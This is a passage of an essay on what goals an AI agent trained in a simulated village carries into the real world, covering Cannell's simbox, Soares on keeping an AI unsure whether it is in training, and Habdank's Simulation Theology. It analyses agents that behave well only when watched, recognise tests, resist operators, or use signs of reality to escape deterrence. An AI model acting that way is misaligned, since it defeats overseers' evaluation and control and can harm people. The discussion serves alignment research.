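A larger village would help a little. With 1,000 villagers, trainers could rule out a cap at 100, but not one at 1,000 or at a million. Villages of different sizes wouldn't by themselves show whether the caretaker values the number of villagers fed or the share, because within any one village the action that feeds the most villagers also feeds the largest share of them. The trainers would need to let the caretaker change the population. For example, 20 strangers might arrive when the caretaker has fed 90 of 100 villagers and has food for only 10 of the strangers. Letting all 20 in would raise the number fed from 90 to 100 but lower the share from 90% to 83%.

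Such tests are worth running, but each covers only the range of outcomes in the simulation. The trainers have to assume that the preference continues in the same way beyond that range, up to eight billion people.

### Options the village never offered

Gaining new abilities can matter more than a change in scale. The caretaker could not create or remove villagers, so nothing in its training showed what its preference implied about doing either.

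In the real world, the caretaker can rent computers to run more copies of the village. If each copy has 100 villagers and costs as much to run as feeding 10 people, then the money that would feed 5,000 people will pay for 500 copies, with 50,000 fed villagers. A caretaker that counts simulated villagers and real people equally, and cares about how many are fed, will spend the money on computers and leave the people hungry.

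Worse still, a caretaker that cared about the share of people who are fed would gain if the hungry died. Suppose six billion people eat without the caretaker's help and two billion go hungry, so that 75% of people are fed. If the two billion died, the share would rise to 100% without any extra meals. The number of fed people would stay at six billion, so a caretaker that cared about the number would gain nothing. The two preferences looked equally kind in the village because nobody there could die.

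Capping what an agent wants may be less safe than it seems, because the cap doesn't limit how hard the agent will work to be certain of getting it. If the caretaker is 99.9% sure that it can feed its 100 people next year, it can still become slightly more certain by buying warehouses and hiring guards. It values nothing else, so that small gain may decide everything it does. The same is true of a caretaker that wants to protect 100 particular villagers from every possible power cut.

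### Four responses to the villagers left behind

None of these preferences determines whether a villager should still count once the caretaker knows that the village is software. The caretaker might respond in four ways.

The caretaker could stay loyal to the villagers and keep their simulation running. To do so, it would have to care about those individuals rather than their kind, and nothing it valued in them could depend on their being made of flesh. It might have reached Chalmers's view that simulated things are real digital objects, or it might never have considered whether the villagers were real. The outcome for real people depends on how secure the caretaker wants the simulation to be. One computer uses little electricity, so a caretaker that was content to pay the bill would be harmless. But the company may want to reuse the computer, which would give the caretaker a motive to stop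 it.

An agent that cares about anything that gets hungry, or anything with a mind, could instead care about both villagers and real people, if it believed that both qualified. Real people would receive nearly all the food at first because they far outnumber the villagers. But the proportions could change, since villages are easy to copy. With 80 million copies, there would be as many villagers as real people.

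The company would presumably prefer the caretaker to switch to real people. The caretaker might switch if its attitude was always about people with minds and it decided the villagers had none. It might also switch for a shallower reason, such as a habit of feeding whoever is nearby.

If an agent cares only about people it believes are real, doubt about whether they are real can weaken its concern. Chalmers imagines someone who knows that in nine out of ten countries all the zebras in zoos are holograms. Without any sign that their own country is special, this person should be 90% confident that a zebra they see in a zoo is a hologram, even if it is real. He argues that the same reasoning applies to worlds. A caretaker that believed nine out of ten cities like this one were simulated, and cared only about real people, would therefore give each person a tenth of their normal weight. It would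 choose between two hungry people as before, but it would sacrifice less for either of them. An agent that cared about both real and simulated people would not reduce anyone's weight in this way. So a company that wants its agent to protect real people has a reason not to teach it that simulated people don't matter.

Finally, the caretaker might stop caring about both. This could happen if its attitude was about green bars or reward and the city had neither, or if it decided that its concern for the villagers was a product of training and then took the same view of its concern for anyone else. It would keep its skills, its bank account and perhaps a tendency to stay near a power supply. It need not want to harm people, but it would have no reason to avoid harming them when they were in the way.

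### Whether a simulated life can be good

Loyalty to the villagers makes more sense if their lives can go well or badly. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers defends the claim that we can live a good life in a simulation. He argues that if simulated objects are real, such a life isn't an illusion, which removes one reason some people give for thinking it would have no value. He is also tempted by the claim that a simulated life is roughly as good as an unsimulated one when the two worlds have the same structure and contain corresponding minds. He says "roughly" because an unsimulated world might have some extra value, for example from nature.

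The philosopher Christopher Peacocke rejects the premise that simulated objects are real. Chalmers holds that space is whatever plays the role of space. Peacocke objects by imagining a flat world of sounds in which each sound affects only those close to it in pitch, much as things in space mainly affect what is near them. Pitch then plays part of the role of a third dimension, but Peacocke holds that it is still pitch, not space. By the same reasoning, villager 12 might have no real house and no real place to stand. Chalmers replies that if we learned that one of our own three dimensions had always been pitch, we would conclude that space was partly made of pitch, not that the dimension was missing. His reply is strongest for someone who has always lived in such a world, as the villagers have.

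In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider (2024) argues that a simulated world can be real and still deceive its inhabitants. She describes an AI called Pandora that builds a simulated world and gives it false laws of nature, a fake history and an invented religion. Everything in that world exists, yet its inhabitants are wrong about most of what matters to them. Schneider is concerned with what they can know, but deception may also make a life worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recounts Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people feel that his life is worse than one that feels exactly the same but contains no deception. So even if the objects in a simulation are real, the lives there may not be good.

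Grace Helton raises a problem closer to the caretaker's. Simulators might fill a world with apparent people who have no minds, either to save resources or to avoid suffering. The one person with a mind would then live among others who couldn't love or understand them. Chalmers agrees that this would be very bad. He thinks it matters more whether other people have minds than whether we know they do. In his view, if other people have minds and I believe it without good reason, my situation is only a little worse than if I knew it.

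Chalmers doubts that many conscious beings live in simulations with only one mind, even if simulators build a lot of them. One simulation full of minds might contain a billion, far more than a million single-mind simulations combined. But he concedes that Helton's argument may give us some reason to hope that we aren't in a simulation.

The numerical reply doesn't show that the villagers are conscious, because it concerns where most conscious beings are likely to be, not whether a given village contains any. The company had both of Helton's motives for leaving minds out. A villager that consists of little more than a hunger level takes little computing power to run, and nobody suffers when the caretaker makes mistakes. If the village has no minds, feeding villager 12 doesn't help villager 12, and a loyal caretaker may be taking electricity from real people for nobody's benefit.

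Villagers with rich conversation and plans of their own would be a harder case. Chalmers thinks beings that behave exactly like us without consciousness, perhaps along the lines of sophisticated language models, may not be possible but are hard to rule out. A caretaker that was unsure could weigh each villager by the probability $q$ that it has a mind. With only 100 villagers, this makes little difference in a world of eight billion people. But suppose the caretaker wants to maximize the expected number of minds it feeds, and running a copy of the village takes the same resources as feeding 10 people. The copy adds $100q$ expected minds and the meals feed 10, so the caretaker will prefer the copy whenever $q$ is above 0.1, even if it thinks the villagers probably don't have minds.

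### The experience machine

In a 1974 passage quoted in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they desired, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. He asked whether people should plug into the machine for life, giving up the real world for a simulated one, and he expected most to refuse. Philosophers have widely taken this refusal as evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself.

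*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students chose reality when given Nozick's scenario. This preference matters for an agent that might choose on other people's behalf. If the caretaker cared about people feeling fed, it could satisfy that attitude more easily with a machine than with food, and if it thought a simulated life was as good as a real one, it would see no loss. Yet it might never enter the machine itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who wanted to maximize total happiness would do better to stay outside and persuade two other people to enter.

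Nozick's question is about entering a simulation, but the caretaker has to decide how to treat one that it has left or discovers it has always lived in. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested a version closer to the caretaker's situation in his 2010 paper "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, undergraduates new to philosophy imagined a visitor coming to their door one Saturday morning. He explains that there has been a mistake, that their brain has been plugged into an experience machine, and that their whole life so far has been a computer program. The students had to say whether they would like to be unplugged.

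De Brigard varied what the students were told about their life outside. Of those told nothing about it, 54% chose to return to reality, compared with 13% of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. He attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

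*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that each group had 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student, and only the result for the prison stands out clearly. In another version, De Brigard told participants that their life outside was not at all like the life they had experienced so far, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith, the second philosopher to run such a test, criticised the small groups and noted that leaving the machine meant losing everyone the participant knew. If people stay for that reason, they may be showing loyalty rather than a bias.

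In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) argued that status quo bias, a preference for the familiar, explains most people's choices. He used the story of a traveller who leaves the machine and finds that nearly all his friends and family don't exist in reality or are in machines of their own. The traveller finds his father, but after a few conversations this man turns out not to be the person he knew as Dad. By 2018 Weijers was asking whether relationships might account for most or all of the effect. In his new test, 42% of 140 people thought they should enter a machine that would give them only simulated company. The figure rose to 68% among another 101 people, who read that their friends and family had already gone into machines.

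This doesn't mean that people are indifferent to reality. De Brigard's scenarios differed in how pleasant life outside would be, so Rowland asked 81 people what a stranger named Boris should choose if he would be equally happy inside the machine and outside it. Seventy-three said that he should choose the real life. The survey didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice didn't matter. Most said that reality was important in itself. Rowland suggests that many people value contact with reality but value pleasure more, which would also explain why so few of De Brigard's students chose prison.

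### How far this evidence applies to an artificial agent

In the surveys, many people say they would want to stay in their world even if they learned it was simulated. This counts against the assumption that an intelligent agent must lose interest in its villagers once it learns they are simulated, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to have any of the four responses.

People may have reasons for staying that an AI lacks. Weijers cites experiments in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other at no cost. Only about 10% did, which fits the general finding that losing something matters to people roughly twice as much as gaining its equivalent. Nothing in the caretaker's training gave it this asymmetry. It might still resist change to protect its goal, but it would resist just as firmly if it had settled on feeding real people. An agent that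 had learned from human writing before it entered the village might give the answers people give, but it is less clear whether it would also act on them.

The surveys are also about what is best for the person who enters the machine, while a caretaker has to decide whom to help. Some participants considered other people anyway. One of those who refused Nozick's machine wrote "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in a later survey said she couldn't ignore her husband and son. Researchers treat such answers as errors, because Nozick asked people to set their duties aside. But they may be the most relevant answers for predicting what a caretaker would do, although nobody designed the surveys to collect them.

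Smith argued that surveys can't show how people would choose, because participants can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision. The Encyclopedia replies that this detachment is an advantage, since philosophers want considered judgments about what is valuable, not forecasts of behavior. That is a reasonable defense of the surveys as philosophy, but someone who wants to know what an AI will do needs a forecast, so Smith's objection still applies there.

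Even as a record of opinion, the results depend heavily on the wording. Weijers found that only 16% would enter Nozick's machine, but 55% would send in a stranger who had already spent half his life there and enjoyed that half more. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, mentions risk aversion as another influence. A caretaker might likewise respond differently depending on who told it about the simulation and what they offered it instead. It might also not believe them. De Brigard's students knew that nobody was going to unplug them, and an agent that had heard many invented stories in training could assume the truth was also invented.

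## Raising agents in simulated worlds, and whether they would notice leaving

The company in the running example trained its caretaker in a village and only afterwards asked what the agent had learned to care about. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, thinks developers should build simulated worlds to find this out. He describes the plan in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), where LOVE stands for learning others' values or empowerment. Engineers already test nuclear weapons and cars in simulations. Cannell thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn about as broadly as a person, is probably far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so developers should test it in simulations first too.

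### The simbox

A simbox, short for "simulation sandbox", is a closed simulated world in which a small society of agents grows up without knowing the world is simulated. The simplest could be a text adventure, in which the agents type commands and a language model describes what happens. Later ones might resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would look more like *The Matrix*.

These worlds contain no computers, and the agents have no words for computation or simulation. Cannell argues that this keeps even a very able mind from becoming dangerous. If the mathematician John von Neumann had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, and more probably a farmer. Magic replaces technology and gives the agents a hard puzzle they have practical reasons to solve. It can include counterparts of nuclear weapons or of copying a mind into a machine.

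Panels of human judges watch the agents and score how far each one acts as the other agents would want, especially when its own interests differ from theirs. The judges can also inspect the agents' thoughts. Developers train simpler AI systems to predict the scores, which lets them assess more worlds than people have time to watch. The agents never learn their scores, so they can't learn to please the judges.

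In the most ambitious test, one agent acquires enough magic to decide the fate of its world. It can either give up its own life to revive all the other agents and give them lasting power, or keep permanent power for itself and leave them dead. Cannell chose this test as a stand-in for a situation people may one day face with a powerful AI. He judges the agent by what it does after taking over. He doesn't count conquest itself as a failure, because a well-meaning agent might take over to stop a worse one.

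Cannell also suggests letting the losing agents judge the winners. Developers could copy the losers out of several finished worlds, show them how each winner behaved, and ask which world they would like to live in. This would measure each winner by how much better or worse off it left the other agents.

### The agents

The agents Cannell wants to test start out selfish. At first they seek empowerment, the ability to influence their own future, which researchers often measure as

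$I(A; O)$,

the mutual information between an agent's actions $A$ and its later observations $O$. This is zero for an agent in a cell where the same things happen whatever it does, and higher for one that can open the door. Seeking empowerment gives an agent a reason to learn long before it has any particular goal.

An agent that lives among others has to predict them, so it builds models of what they want. The designers then connect these models to the agent's own goals. Cannell describes the change in words, but a simple version of it would be

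$U = (1 - w)\,E + w \sum_j c_j \hat{U}_j$,

where $E$ is the agent's own empowerment, $\hat{U}_j$ is its estimate of how well things are going for agent $j$, and $c_j$ is the weight it gives to that agent. As the agent matures, $w$ rises from 0 to 1. If it rises too early, the agent may never learn to understand the others properly. If it rises too late, the result may be a powerful selfish agent.

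To make the connection, the designers have to find the right models in a large network that arranges itself as it learns. Cannell thinks evolution solved a similar problem with crude innate detectors. Babies are born with something not much better than a smiley-face detector, but it responds to real faces more than to other things, which is enough to link it to the accurate face recognition that develops later. Designers could train early agents in a simulated world, find the part of the network that represents what others want, trim it, and build it into later agents as a starting detector.

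If this worked, an agent would care about anything that has aims of its own. This is closest to "anything in the villagers' role" among the five candidates for the caretaker's attitude, though the role here is much richer than getting hungry and eating. In a city, it would include people and perhaps cats, companies and other AI agents.

### Would conduct inside predict conduct outside?

We can reconstruct Cannell's argument as follows.

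1. The agents believe their world is real and don't know that anyone is judging them, so their choices show what they want.
2. Their world offers them the kinds of choice that a powerful AI would have in ours.
3. The judges can distinguish altruism from behaviour that resembles it.
4. An agent's treatment of others depends mainly on its design and on growing up among others, and not much on the physics or technology of its world.
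5. This remains true when agents become more capable than any in the simbox.
6. So if a design does well in many simboxes, agents of that design will probably treat people well.

Cannell isn't worried that agents will discover the simulation and hack their way out of it, which he calls bad science fiction. He worries more about religion. Suppose a selfish agent values keeping power at $V$, and gives probability $p$ to an afterlife in which it would receive a reward worth $R$ for having sacrificed itself. It will choose the sacrifice whenever

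$pR > V$.

If $p$ is only 1% but $R$ is 1,000 times $V$, the left side is ten times the right. The judges would see a selfish agent behave exactly like an altruistic one. The agent needs only the idea that someone is watching and will reward or punish it later, not a concept of a computer. In a simbox, someone is in fact watching.

The judges could look for such beliefs in an agent's mind, but Cannell thinks that checking for them at every important decision may be impractical. He would rather give the agents a culture in which nobody expects to be judged, or in which the judgment has nothing to do with altruism. The Aztecs, for example, reserved one paradise for people who died by lightning, by drowning or from certain diseases. Belief in a judged afterlife has appeared repeatedly in human history, which is not encouraging, and Cannell remarks that if our own world is a simbox, it seems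 poorly designed. He takes some hope from Confucianism and Greek philosophy. But designers can only choose a society's starting beliefs, and agents clever enough to master magic may come up with the idea of a judge themselves.

Making the choices in a simbox resemble real ones is also hard. One reviewer of the proposal pointed out that a simulated village might be enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but not to show how an agent treats outsiders. The reviewer also worried that agents in a world with few resources would be less ambitious than they would be in ours. Cannell replied that a world can look huge without much computation, because the software only has to compute the details that somebody observes, as video games do. This would work until an agent tried to use a planet's worth of resources. The software would then have to simulate the result or stop the agent from getting them.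 A real AI might also gain power in many small steps, without ever having to choose between its life and everyone else's.

Even a clear sacrifice can be hard to interpret, because an agent might give its life out of concern for others, loyalty to its own companions, or a wish for glory. Some difficult cases can't arise in a world without computers. The reviewer asked how an agent would handle mind uploading, where it would have to tell a faithful copy of a person from something that only seemed like one. Cannell agreed that this mattered and thought magic might provide a counterpart in the simulation, though perhaps not one that would be easy to build.

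Many successful tests would also be weaker evidence than they seem. If agents of a certain design each had a 3% chance of choosing power, 100 independent agents would still all choose the sacrifice about 5% of the time. The agents may not be independent, because Cannell expects computer memory to be so scarce that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at full speed only if they shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. Testing 100 such agents would give much less evidence than testing 100 separate ones.

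Cannell claims that an agent's treatment of others depends mainly on its design, but he also thinks that learning systems end up with similar structures whatever design they start from, and that the data they learn from is the most important influence on what they become. If so, a design that produces kind agents in a world of villages and magic might not produce them in a world of stock markets and social media. Cannell could answer that the machinery for adopting other agents' goals is part of the design and works for whatever agents the system encounters. The simboxes are supposed to test this hypothesis, and they can do so in many different simulated worlds, but not in the real one.

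### Behaviour that appears only with greater capability

*AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, raises a more general objection. It concerns the "first critical try", the first time an AI capable of killing everyone is running. A 2023 forum thread, *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?*, quotes two difficulties from the list. Developers have to succeed on this try because a failure would leave nobody to try again. And they can train and correct an AI only in safe conditions, so its good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous ones.

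A simbox seems to offer a way round this, because an agent can destroy its whole world and the developers can start again. But the magic gives the agent power without necessarily making it more intelligent. The test can therefore show whether power corrupts a mind of roughly human ability, but not what a far more intelligent mind would think of, such as a plan for deceiving its judges or a new interpretation of its goals. Cannell would raise the agents' ability in stages, eventually a little beyond the human level in some respects, and use the scores to predict how more capable agents would behave. The trend would be useful evidence, but some behaviour might appear only above the tested range, such as a limit on how many people an agent cares to feed.

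One participant in the thread added that no simulation can match reality exactly, because reality contains at least one more simulation than the simulated world does. Cannell called this a type error. He compared it to accepting that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, works on Wikipedia but denying that it would work on news articles, the game of Go or videos. He is right that a good design for learning works on many kinds of material. But his argument needs a particular attitude to others to carry over, and the success of transformers is weak evidence for that, because a transformer trained on Wikipedia and one trained to play Go learn different things.

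### An agent that finds itself in the world

Another participant asked what would happen to an agent that left the simulation. Cannell's simulated worlds keep mind and matter separate, so an agent's mind doesn't run on anything inside its world, where the physics doesn't allow for computers. If the agent came out into our world, it would find that it was a physical thing, a program running on a machine in a particular building.

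This would be an ontological shift about the agent itself, like the one Turner's AI goes through when it learns that it runs on a server farm. The caretaker would learn in the city that the company can copy it, edit it or switch it off, and none of its habits dealt with these possibilities.

Cannell replied that people held similar beliefs about mind and matter for much of history, and certainly do not automatically know that their minds are physical computations. He thought it unlikely that an AI could be powerful enough to worry about but unable to revise its beliefs after leaving the simulation. That is plausible for beliefs, but an agent that fully understands its new position can still have several ways to apply its old attitudes to it, as the caretaker does with the word "villager".

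His main reply, in *Do we have a plan for the first critical try problem*, was that the question is not especially relevant to his proposal. In the main plan, developers use the simbox to find a design that reliably produces altruistic agents, then use this design to train new agents in the real world. They don't need to move an agent's memories, or even its whole trained network, out of the simulation.

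### What transferring the design leaves unsolved

This reply removes much of the translation problem. The first caretaker never leaves its village. The company keeps the design and raises a second caretaker among real people, so that its concepts of people and food come from the city. Even a narrow attachment might then do some good. A caretaker designed to become loyal to those it grows up with would cling to the old computer if the company let it out of the village, but a new one of the same design would become loyal to people in the city. (It might care only about the ones it knew, which would leave out most of the eight billion.)

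However, the new agent would know things the tested ones didn't. A caretaker that works in a city has to understand computers, and will probably learn that companies test their AI systems. Every agent that passed in the simbox believed nobody was judging it. If the new agent behaves well, the company can't tell from the simbox results whether this is altruism or a wish for approval. The results also don't show what an agent of this design will do once it suspects its judges have stopped watching.

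A new agent may also inherit something that an earlier agent learned in a simulation. If the designers take its starting detector from an early simulated agent, the detector will have learned to recognise others by the signs available in that world. Cannell says the detector can be crude, as long as it matches its target better than it matches anything else. But he adds that innate detectors fail when early experience is too unusual, as when a young animal imprints on the wrong thing. A detector from a village where everyone in need had a red bar might respond to warning lights in the city.

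Cannell doesn't rule out moving whole agents out of a simbox either. He would allow it when the expected benefit was high enough compared with the risk, and he mentions agents that might "graduate". For these agents, all the problems of changing ontology would return.

The plan also depends on agents not knowing about computers, simulations or safety tests. Most current agents do, because they are built on language models that learn from a large part of the internet. Cannell says that nobody should try to put such an agent in a simbox. It could be hard to contain, and its awareness of simulations could spoil the test. If it passed, it might only have recognised the test, since some models behave better when they think someone is evaluating them.

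A developer could train an agent on text with every mention of modern technology removed, but the agent would lack much of what makes language models useful. Cannell expects simboxes to add little to the cost of developing AGI, perhaps one extra training run, because developers do many experimental runs anyway and could do them in simulations. This assumes developers are willing to experiment on agents that have never read the internet. A company that has already built its business on language models would have to start a second research programme.

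### Keeping an agent unsure

If an agent already knows about simulations, developers might try to use that knowledge. Several people have proposed keeping an AI unsure whether it is still in training. An AI that betrayed its operators during training would receive a penalty, so an AI that can't rule out being in training has a reason to behave. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to still being in training, $L$ what it would lose by a betrayal there, and $G$ what it would gain by a betrayal in the real world. It will behave as long as

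$pL > (1 - p)G$.

If $p$ is 90%, the AI will behave as long as the gain is less than nine times the loss, even if its values aren't good.

Nate Soares, who also criticised Turner's diamond story, considers the approach extremely unpromising. Training might have produced an AI that doesn't care about the penalty, in which case its doubts won't restrain it. But most of his case is about how hard it would be to keep a very intelligent AI in doubt. He asks us to imagine that slow, rather dim aliens have a copy of our mind and run it through a series of nested simulations, and to consider how we would know when we had finally reached the outside.

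Soares's first answer is that reality would be the first place large enough to contain a plausible explanation of how the AI and its makers came to exist. The caretaker's village has no chip factories or history of computing, and the caretaker's makers don't appear in it. The city has offices where people remember writing the caretaker's software, and those people have parents and school records. Reality would also be the first place with far more computing power than the AI itself, which the AI could confirm by experimenting with flowing liquids, for example.

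Reality may also be the first place where the AI sees responses to its actions that would be too difficult to fake. Suppose a superintelligent AI makes some clever trades on a stock market, and people respond with a billion additional trades over the next 24 hours. The operators of a simulation could easily invent a billion foolish trades, but it would be much harder to invent a billion that looked like the work of intelligent people reacting to a strategy the operators themselves couldn't understand.

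Finally, the laws of physics may be simpler than the rules of any simulation people could write. Minecraft is full of arbitrary details, and its source code is probably much more complicated than the laws of nature. An AI in a world like that could conclude that somebody had made that world. In a world with very simple laws, the hypothesis that the world is simulated may be more complicated than the hypothesis that it simply exists. Soares is less sure of this point and allows that the metaphysics behind it may be confused.

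A numerical example shows how much such evidence matters. Suppose an AI has been through nine simulations and now enters a tenth world. It thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be the real one, so it gives odds of 9 to 1 that this is another simulation. It then observes something 1,000 times as likely in reality as in a simulation. The odds become 9 to 1,000, so $p$ falls from 90% to below 1%. By the formula above, the AI will now behave only if it could gain less than about a hundredth of what it could lose.

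### How far Soares's argument reaches

Soares concedes that the operators could, in principle, maintain the deception by catching each check the AI made and falsifying the result. If it tested how much computing power its world contained, they could give it a false memory of having found a great deal. The AI could respond by factoring a very large number, which takes a lot of computing power, and using the factors throughout its later reasoning. If the memory was false, the factors would be wrong and would cause errors wherever the AI used them. The operators could correct these errors too, but they would have to do this for every check that an increasingly intelligent AI might invent. They would also have to notice when it began to question features of its world, such as why signs in Minecraft are in English.

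Soares argues that people who understood an AI's mind this well could use that understanding to build a friendly AI that they didn't need to deceive. The plan also gives the AI a reason to protect itself against its operators, because it will remain in doubt only if it knows they are willing to tamper with its mind.

One commenter on Soares's argument objected that nobody has a plausible explanation of how the universe began, so by Soares's first test we would have to conclude that we are in a simulation. But the test is a comparison between worlds, and an AI that had lived in both would still find far more explanation of our world's origin inside our world than of Minecraft's origin inside Minecraft. Another commenter estimated that a distant future civilisation could run a simulation indistinguishable from reality with a tiny fraction of its resources. This may be true, but the caretaker's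 company does not have the resources of such a civilisation.

The reviewer of Cannell's proposal made the better objection that people can't tell a real stock market from a fake one unless they have experience of real ones, and that an agent with limited computing power might do no better. Soares's argument is about a superintelligent AI, but a less capable agent might mistake a simulation for reality, or the reverse, because it never thinks to look for the right signs or can't interpret them.

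The signs also matter less to Cannell's plan than to a plan that keeps the agent in doubt. They help an agent that knows what a simulation is and has seen more than one world. An agent that spends its whole life in a village with no word for "computer" has nothing to compare the village with, and might explain its odd features by magic.

One commenter suggested that an AI might recognise the real world by a more ordinary sign, its monotony. Developers train a general AI on a very wide range of material, but a customer usually wants it to do one narrow job, in which each input follows closely from the last. Another commenter pointed out that such differences can matter even if the AI never considers whether it is in a simulation. A caretaker that drives the same van along the same streets for a year may start to behave differently simply because its training never covered that situation.

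### Simulation Theology

Cannell wants his agents to have no idea that they are in a simulation, and especially no belief in a judge. In *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), Josef Habdank of the technology company DXC proposes teaching AI systems something close to the belief that Cannell tries to keep out. The worldview, which Habdank calls Simulation Theology, holds that our whole universe is a simulation and that its creator, the Higher-Level Optimizer, is using it to train humanity.

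Habdank bases this on how engineers train robots. They run many simulated robots at once, use all their experience to improve a shared network, and then put the network into a physical robot. In Simulation Theology, each human life similarly contributes to a shared human network that the creator may eventually use outside the simulation, but AI systems can't contribute to it. An AI that harmed humanity would therefore make the simulation less useful, and the creator might end the simulation and the AI with it.

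The details of the worldview are meant to close loopholes. An AI might think of keeping people safe by enslaving them or entertaining them endlessly, but this would spoil the training, because the creator needs varied and freely lived lives. An AI can't replace humanity, because its own experience is of no use to the network. It also can't know exactly what the creator wants, so it has no authority to harm anyone on the creator's behalf, even if it seems to receive a message telling it to.

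An earlier version of the paper compares current AI systems with psychopaths who behave well only when watched. Habdank argued there that belief in a God who sees everything and punishes wrongdoing can restrain such people in private too, and that an AI might respond to an equivalent belief framed in terms of computation. The revised version relies less on fear. Habdank now asks the AI to see human flourishing as the purpose of its world, with the threat of termination as a backstop.

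The AI doesn't have to be certain of any of this. Habdank gives the condition for deterrence as

$pqL > G$.

The natural reading is that $p$ is the AI's confidence in the worldview, $q$ is the chance that a harmful act would cause the simulation to end if the worldview is true, $L$ is what the AI would lose, and $G$ is what it would gain from the act. If $q$ is 10% and $L$ is 1,000 times $G$, any confidence above 1% satisfies the condition. This condition has the same form as $pR > V$, under which a selfish agent would pass Cannell's final test. Cannell regards such behaviour as a false result, because he wants to know what the agent would do without the belief. Habdank accepts it as a second line of defence.

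When small probabilities matter this much, rival beliefs can matter just as much. An AI might give the same 1% to a creator who is really interested in AI and would end any simulation in which people held AI back. That possibility would give it an equally strong reason to resist human control. Habdank answers that an AI can't know what the creator wants and should defer to people when in doubt. But that rule is part of Simulation Theology, so an AI that doubted the worldview could also doubt the rule.

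Soares's signs of reality are less of a problem for Simulation Theology than for the plan of keeping an AI in doubt about its training. A simulation the size of the universe could contain the AI's makers, their history and a working stock market. Of these signs, only the simplicity of physical law would count against it. Habdank acknowledges, however, that an AI might lose confidence in Simulation Theology after further thought and conclude that its designers had deceived it. He therefore wants developers to present it openly as a constructed hypothesis that nobody can currently confirm or rule out, and to keep using other safety measures.

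### The proposed tests

Habdank proposes comparing nine versions of the same model. A0 receives no further training, and the others receive the same amount of training by the same method, but with different content. A6 is trained on the full worldview, and the table lists the alternatives to it.

| Version | Content of the training | What it would mean if this version did as well as A6 |
|---|---|---|
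| A1 | Ordinary safety training | Any further safety training has the same effect |
| A2 | An all-seeing observer, with no consequences | Belief in being observed is enough |
| A3 | A threat of shutdown or punishment, with no all-seeing observer | Fear is enough |
| A4 | The AI's survival depends on human welfare, with no simulation | A shared interest is enough |
| A5 | A plain statement that human flourishing matters | The purpose is enough |
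| A7 | An equally elaborate worldview with no bearing on safety | The effect comes from having a story, whatever it is about |
| A8 | The same rules of conduct, with no worldview behind them | The rules are enough |

The main measurements are how often a model covertly takes harmful actions, whether it accepts being shut down, and how much its behaviour differs between similar situations depending on whether it seems to be observed. To tell whether a model has adopted the worldview, Habdank looks for good behaviour that extends to unfamiliar situations, withstands arguments against the worldview, and strengthens or weakens as training raises or lowers the model's confidence in it. Talk of the creator in the model's reasoning would not count as evidence, since a model can learn the vocabulary without the values. He also wants researchers to look inside the model for a difference between holding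 the worldview and imitating someone who does.

Researchers would start by putting instructions in a model's system prompt, the text it reads before each conversation. They would then train existing models on the different kinds of content, study what had changed inside them, and eventually include the worldview in the data a new model first learns from. The paper reports no results from these stages. Nobody has yet trained a model on Simulation Theology, so its effect on behaviour is still a hypothesis.

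One reason to test Simulation Theology before relying on it is that it would teach an AI that everyone it meets is simulated. An AI that cared only about real people would then give them less weight, like the caretaker that suspected its city was simulated, and its treatment of them would depend more on its interest in keeping the simulation running. A caretaker in this position might feed people only as much as it thought the creator required. The comparison with A8 could help reveal this problem, since a model trained on the rules alone would have no reason to think of people as simulated and might protect them better.

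## Experiments on what carries over from training environments

Habdank's tests are still a proposal, but researchers have run other experiments on what agents keep when they leave their training environment. Some moved a policy from a simulator to a real robot and measured its skill. Others changed one detail of a game to find out what goal the agent had been pursuing. Still others told a model that its situation was simulated to see whether its behavior changed.

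### Do skills carry over?

A policy that works well in a simulator often fails at first on a real robot. Real joints have more friction than simulated ones, cameras add noise and motors respond late. Training by trial and error can make this worse, because it rewards the policy for exploiting quirks of the simulator, such as a box that slides too easily.

A common remedy is domain randomization, which means training across many varied simulators. Before each practice run, the software picks a set of physical and visual details, $\xi$, at random from a distribution $p(\xi)$. These details might include the weight of a box, the friction of the floor and the colour of the light. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

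$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}[G(\pi, \xi)]$,

where $G(\pi, \xi)$ is the total reward that the policy earns in the simulator with those details. No single simulator has to be accurate. If the real world resembles one more draw from $p(\xi)$, a policy that copes with the simulators will probably cope with it too. The caretaker could practise with sacks of many weights on wet and dry ground, and then carry real sacks unlike any it had met. It might carry them more slowly than necessary, since a grip that holds every sack is too careful for most of them.

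In *VIRAL*, Tairan He and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a humanoid robot to walk while picking up and putting down objects, guided by a colour camera. They randomized the lighting, materials, camera settings, image quality and sensor delays. They also adjusted the simulated hands and cameras to match the real ones, so randomization alone did not close the gap between simulation and reality. After training entirely in simulation, the policy repeated the task up to 54 times in a row on a real robot.

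Success with domain randomization is not evidence that goals carry over. Domain randomization varies how the simulated world looks and moves, but usually keeps the same rule for giving reward. If two goals earn the same reward in every simulator the software can generate, the reward won't favour either of them. For example, a robot that carries a box to a table might be aiming for the table or for a spot two metres ahead. If every simulated table is two metres ahead, changing the lighting won't separate these goals.

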